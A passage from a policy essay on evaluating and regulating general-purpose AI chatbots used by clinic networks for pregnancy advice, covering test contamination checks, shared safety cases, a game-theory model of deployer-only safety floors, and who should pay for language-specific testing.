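However, once a shared test's messages are online, they may end up in training data, and a model could learn the right answers to those 150 messages without getting any better at new ones. Each network can check for this by adding fresh messages written from the same recipe. Suppose a model fails none of the 150 shared messages but six of 60 fresh ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, all six failures would fall among the fresh messages by chance only about once in 2,200 times. The network should then ignore the score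 on the shared set.

Leaks matter more for tests of whether a model will help with weapons, because the prompts might be useful to an attacker. A clinic doesn't need those prompts, since it can rely on the developer or an outside assessor for that hazard and have its own nurses work on test messages about pregnancy.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A chipmaker can tell carmakers what it assumed without revealing the design, and companies usually share SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement. None of the nine items requires a developer to reveal its training data, model weights or exact filter rules. Embarrassment is a poor reason for a developer to withhold a high failure rate in Hausa from a clinic that is about to use the model in that language.

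### Uses that nobody foresaw

The objection that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model is harder to answer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI that does one task, and that those tools carry assumptions about what AI is like. A list of hazards and user groups could have the same flaw, since a developer can easily write one for a system that reads X-rays but could never finish one for a chatbot.

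In the car industry, a parts supplier can state the use it assumed and leave the carmaker to compare that with the real use. The same practice would help a clinic even if the developer had never thought of pregnancy advice. If the developer wrote that it had assumed an adult user who can call an emergency service, the nurses would see the problem at once. But this doesn't help with assumptions the developer doesn't know it is making.

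Railways also have a middle layer, the generic application, which is mostly missing from AI. Nobody expects the maker of a wheel sensor to consider every road in Europe, because another company writes a safety case for a standard crossing. A health ministry or a group of charities could do the same for pregnancy advice by text message. It would choose the hazards, write the scoring guide, list the conditions of use and test several models in several languages. Each clinic network would then only have to show that its own service fits that safety case. A developer that knows nothing about antenatal care could leave this work to people with that expertise.

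A mistake in the shared case would spread to every service that relied on it. If the case left out women who share a phone, 50 networks might leave them out too. Each network should still ask its own nurses what the case is missing.

### False reassurance

A completed page might make a service look safer than it is. Like the safety case for the lost Nimrod aircraft, it could become a paperwork exercise. The network can reduce this risk by giving the page an expiry date and having someone with no stake in the launch read it. It should also leave entries marked "unknown" until there is evidence to replace them.

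A developer could also misuse the conditions of use to shift blame. If it required a clinician to read every reply, it could blame the clinic for any bad answer, even if no clinic could comply. The network, for example, could not spare the 33 hours of nursing time a day that this would take. Developers should therefore say whether they know of any deployer that has met their conditions, and what that required.

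### When rules apply only to the deployer

Governments and donors could make the same mistake by placing every safety duty on the organisation closest to the user. This can make the final product less safe, even though that organisation knows its users best. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this can happen.

The model has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A second firm, often a deployer, adapts the AI for a particular use and may make it safer before selling the product. The two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both.

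In an earlier, simpler version of the model, Laufer and colleagues consider safety alone. If the developer brings safety to a level *g* and the deployer raises it to *s*, their profits are:

developer's profit = δrs − c₀g²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here *r* is the revenue for each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because costs rise with the square of the investment, each further improvement is more expensive than the last. One of the paper's examples sets *r*, c₀ and c₁ to 1. If the firms also split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

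| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Deployer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80, deployer only | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

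Without regulation, final safety is 0.50. A floor of 0.49 lowers it slightly, because the developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 whatever happens. The developer therefore stops investing, leaves all the safety work to the deployer and makes more money. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter.

A strict floor for the deployer alone raises safety in this example, but the developer takes all the profit, so a deployer with slightly higher costs would close. When both firms have a suitable floor, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would have liked to promise the other a larger investment, but neither could trust the other's promise without a rule to enforce it.

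Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where safety is the only quality and both firms get part of the revenue, at least one weak safety floor on the deployer backfires. A floor is weak if it is at or below the level of safety the firms would reach without it. In the later version, which adds performance as a second quality, they prove a similar result, provided that investing in either quality does not make the other too much more expensive.

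Several assumptions make this possible. The developer moves first and can predict how the deployer will respond. Customers pay more for a safer product. Both firms care only about profit, and they always either obey the rule or leave the market. Safety is a single quantity, so the deployer can replace whatever the developer leaves out. The proofs cover one developer and one deployer, without competitors.

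The clinic network does not fit this description well. It sells nothing, and its patients would not pay more for a safer answer. If it downloads a free model under Option B, the developer gets no share of revenue, so the theorem does not apply. Nurses cannot do some of the developer's work, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, and the developer cannot provide a nurse at night. When neither party can do the other's job, the developer has less to gain by leaving work undone.

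In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It also does not show whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes. But it does give a reason to ask what developers would stop doing in response to any rule for deployers. If a ministry required every clinic to test its chatbot but required nothing of the companies that supply the models, a supplier might decide it no longer needed to test health answers itself.

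### Who should pay

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in a new region normally pays for the bridging study. Suppliers likewise pay for their own SOC 2 audits because customers ask for them. In AI, whoever wants to use a product in a new place usually has to pay to find out whether it works there, and for a Hausa-language deployment that may be a charity.

It would be fairer for developers to pay for what only they can supply, such as the configuration, their own results and notice of changes. Deployers should pay to check their own users and services. A developer that advertises support for a language should also pay for a bridging test in that language, because it uses that claim to win customers. Some developers might respond by no longer advertising support for small languages. Their models would work no worse in those languages, and a clinic that uses Hausa, for example, would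 at least know that nobody was vouching for the model in that language.

If no developer will vouch for its model in a language, public money or a foundation grant is the best way to fund a shared test, because every service in that language benefits and none can easily afford the test alone. The organisations that signed the September pledge on languages have already promised benchmarks and could add scoring guides for a few common uses, such as health advice.

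The network has little power to make a developer answer five questions, let alone supply nine items. A donor that pays for 50 services has much more power, and could refuse to fund any model whose developer leaves the questions unanswered.
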